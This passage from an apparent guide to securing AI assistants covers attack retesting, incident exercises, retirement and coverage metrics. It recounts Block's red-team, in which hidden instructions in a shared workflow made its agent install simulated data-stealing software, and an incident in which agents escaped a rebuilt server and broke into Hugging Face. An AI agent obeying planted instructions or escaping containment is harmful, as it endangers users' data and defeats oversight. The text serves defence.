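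Retesting can be quick enough to do after every prompt edit. If the retailer has 100 attack tests and runs each one 50 times, at ten seconds a run, ten copies of the assistant working in parallel would finish in about an hour and a half.

### Joint exercises

A drill for the night shift tests only part of the response. A joint exercise also includes the document owners, the developers, the purchasing team and, if possible, the supplier. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends discussion exercises every quarter, along with simulated attacks and technical drills that measure response times.

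*How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent*, published by the financial technology company Block, is one of the fuller accounts of such an exercise. Block's attack team tried to compromise employees through goose, the company's open-source agent. The first two campaigns failed, largely because of limits on calendar invitations, an update to a connected tool and a typo in the attack. In the third, an employee helping with what looked like a bug report ran a shared workflow with hidden instructions, and the agent installed a simulated data-stealing program.

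Block's response team noticed unusual activity, isolated the affected environment and worked with the attackers to trace the sequence from the agent's prompt to the laptop. Block then applied the findings to earlier stages. The agent's developers made it display the instructions in a shared workflow and strip out invisible characters. The company also restricted calendar invitations from unknown senders, improved its monitoring and added AI-specific steps to its response procedures.

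If a campaign failed because of a typing error, a company that recorded only "attack failed" would wrongly conclude that its defences had worked. Testers should write down why each attempt failed and repeat any that failed by accident.

An exercise is most useful if someone times each hand-off. The retailer's first one might go like this, in invented figures:

| Step | Time after the first refused refund |
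|---|---|
| The SOC receives the alert | 4 minutes |
| The analyst turns off refunds | 20 minutes |
| Someone reaches the policy manager | 9 hours |
| The manager corrects the original policy | 11 hours |
| The testers add the attack to their set | 3 weeks |

A phone number for the policy manager's deputy could save the retailer most of nine hours, compared with at most four minutes for a faster detector.

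Exercises should use realistic material so that responders learn before a real incident whether their AI tools will block it. When Hugging Face's responders gave records of an attack to commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The responders switched to an open-weight model on their own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

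SANS also asks how long a company would need to replace every credential, and when it last actually did so. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists mass replacement of credentials among the responses that worked. A company can do this quickly only if its register shows where the credentials are.

### Incidents that become tests

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends reviewing an incident within one to two weeks of resolving it and assigning an owner to each improvement. The retailer could be stricter and close an incident only after adding a test that the old version fails and the fixed version passes.

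For the crushed-box attack, the testers should write perhaps 20 versions of the line, put some of them in product sheets instead of the policy, and run each many times. They should also update the threat table. If the alert arrived late or the response took too long, fixing the prompt alone would not correct the delay.

OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face incident shows the danger of restoring a service too soon. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, its responders opened a security incident on 5 July over unusual activity on a shared server and brought a rebuilt server online the next day. Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. The rebuild had closed the route the agents used before, but they found another. Testing whether agents could get out by any route, not just the known one, would have had a better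 chance of revealing the problem.

### Retirement

When the retailer replaces its assistant, it has to deal with the old one's credential and several copies of customers' data. ETSI's requirements for this stage do not mention credentials by name, but they do require organisations to involve the people responsible for the data. A full retirement could go like this:

1. Take the assistant off the website, revoke its credentials and confirm that the payment system rejects them.
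2. Stop the nightly feeds, after checking the register for other systems that use the same index.
3. Set aside any records that the law or an open investigation requires, with a date for deleting them.
4. Delete the document index, stored conversations, any fine-tuned model and the backups of all three.
5. Get the supplier's written confirmation that it has deleted its copies.
6. Mark the register entry as retired and keep an alert rule for any attempt to use the old credential.

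The index needs its own step because it contains passages from the documents, which remain there after the originals are deleted. The last step makes any leftover copies of the revoked credential useful for detection, with little extra work. No legitimate program should use a revoked credential, so any attempt means that someone has found an old copy or that the retailer forgot to update a program. SANS recommends decoy credentials for a similar reason, since automated attackers tend to try whatever credentials they find.

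RAND's table has a tick for decommissioning in the design phase. This is sensible because deleting every copy of the data is much easier if the designers decided at the start where copies could go.

### Counting the threats covered from end to end

The threat table also allows a simple measure of progress. Suppose, in invented figures, that the retailer lists 12 threats to its assistant:

| How far the chain reaches | Threats |
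|---|---|
| On the list | 12 |
| Has a control | 9 |
| Also produces a signal | 6 |
| Also has an alert rule | 4 |
| Also has a rehearsed response | 2 |

Two of the 12 threats (17%) are covered from end to end. A manager who saw only the first column of the threat table would report 75%. Two more threats lack only a rehearsal, so the next step could be to run one or two exercises. That could double the end-to-end coverage, and would probably be quicker than finding controls for the three threats that have none.

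The retailer has to count complete rows rather than the entries in each column. If two threats have a rehearsed response and four have an alert rule, these could be six different threats, in which case none would be covered.

The count leaves out a lot, including how much each threat is expected to cost. If the 12 threats together would cost the retailer £200,000 in an average year and the two covered threats account for £10,000 of that, the retailer has covered 17% of its threats but only 5% of its expected losses.

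It also treats every link as perfect. Suppose an attack that gets past the control has a 90% chance of leaving a signal, the rule has an 80% chance of catching that signal, and staff have a 70% chance of responding in time. The chain then works only about half the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5), yet the row counts as covered. A rehearsal from before the last model update also counts, unless the retailer gives each entry an expiry date.

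Staff can raise the score without improving security. Splitting one covered threat into two raises it to three out of 13, or 23%, and deleting uncovered threats can raise it even more. The score also omits threats that nobody has thought of. It can also be too low, because some controls remove a threat completely. If the retailer keeps all secrets out of the system prompt, an attacker can't extract them from it, and a rehearsed response would add little.

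For these reasons, the number is more useful for finding the next gap than for comparing companies or setting bonuses.

### Evidence that connecting the measures helps

No published evidence shows that a register, a threat table, change-triggered retesting or joint exercises reduce the number of successful attacks on AI systems or speed up the response. The case for them rests on reasoning and on incidents in which a missing connection between measures caused visible harm.

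Block reports what it changed after its exercise, but not how long its response took or whether a later attack was less successful. The Coalition for Secure AI's framework lists 80 indicators for connecting AI incidents to the rest of a company's security, including how much hand-off problems prolong an incident, but gives no results for any of them. Gekker and colleagues found that experts, judging work that mostly hasn't happened yet, ranked incident response playbooks for AI third for cost-effectiveness among the priorities they considered, but not among the ten most important.

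The Hugging Face incident is the best evidence that broken hand-offs matter. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to warning signs that OpenAI missed. OpenAI is introducing named teams, severity levels that trigger escalation, clear rules on who may stop an activity, and a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes. It estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may overstate how well the monitoring works, because OpenAI has good reason to present its repairs favourably and monitoring designed after an attack will usually catch that attack.

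The closest available figures measure the benefits of using AI to defend a company, not of connecting the measures that protect its AI. IBM reports that AI and automation in security work save an average of $1.93 million per breach, and eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* gives a reduction of 65 days in the length of a breach, which averages 247 days. Companies that use a lot of security AI may also have larger budgets and better staff, which could explain some of the difference. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* notes that the study covered 602 organisations in 16 countries, and that IBM sells the kinds of product its findings favour. In the same study, 68% of organisations had no finished policy on governing AI, which means few could have had a fully connected programme to measure.

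The retailer can collect some of its own evidence by comparing hand-off times in its first and fourth exercises. Staff also get better at exercises with practice, so at least one should be unannounced.

### A smaller version for a company that only buys AI

Suppose a lettings agency with 12 employees buys an AI assistant that reads email and drafts replies. It has no developers, SIEM or SOC, and the supplier keeps most of the records. The agency can still do the following:

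1. List its AI services in a spreadsheet, with an owner, the data each can reach, and how to turn it off.
2. Connect the assistant only to the shared inbox, not to payroll or the bank, and leave new features off until somebody has looked at them.
3. Write a row for each of its four or five main threats. For a planted instruction in an email, the signal may be an odd draft or a notice from the supplier, and the response is to disconnect the inbox and call the supplier.
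4. Send the assistant ten test emails after any announced update, including one with a harmless planted instruction.
5. Spend an hour twice a year practising the response, including finding the "off" switch and the supplier's security contact.
6. When it leaves the service, revoke the assistant's access to the inbox, delete the stored data and ask the supplier for confirmation.

The agency also needs some assurance about the part it can't see. Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* advises customers to obtain the provider's audit report or certification, look for gaps that affect their use, and raise any concerns. For example, a report might cover the provider's servers but not the connection to the agency's email. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* is also meant for smaller organisations and buyers of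 AI services.

SANS also asks what a company would do if a supplier's internal test broke into its systems, a question few small companies will have considered. The plan should state whom to call, what records to request and what the company owes its customers. The agency could put this on the same page as the instructions for turning the assistant off.
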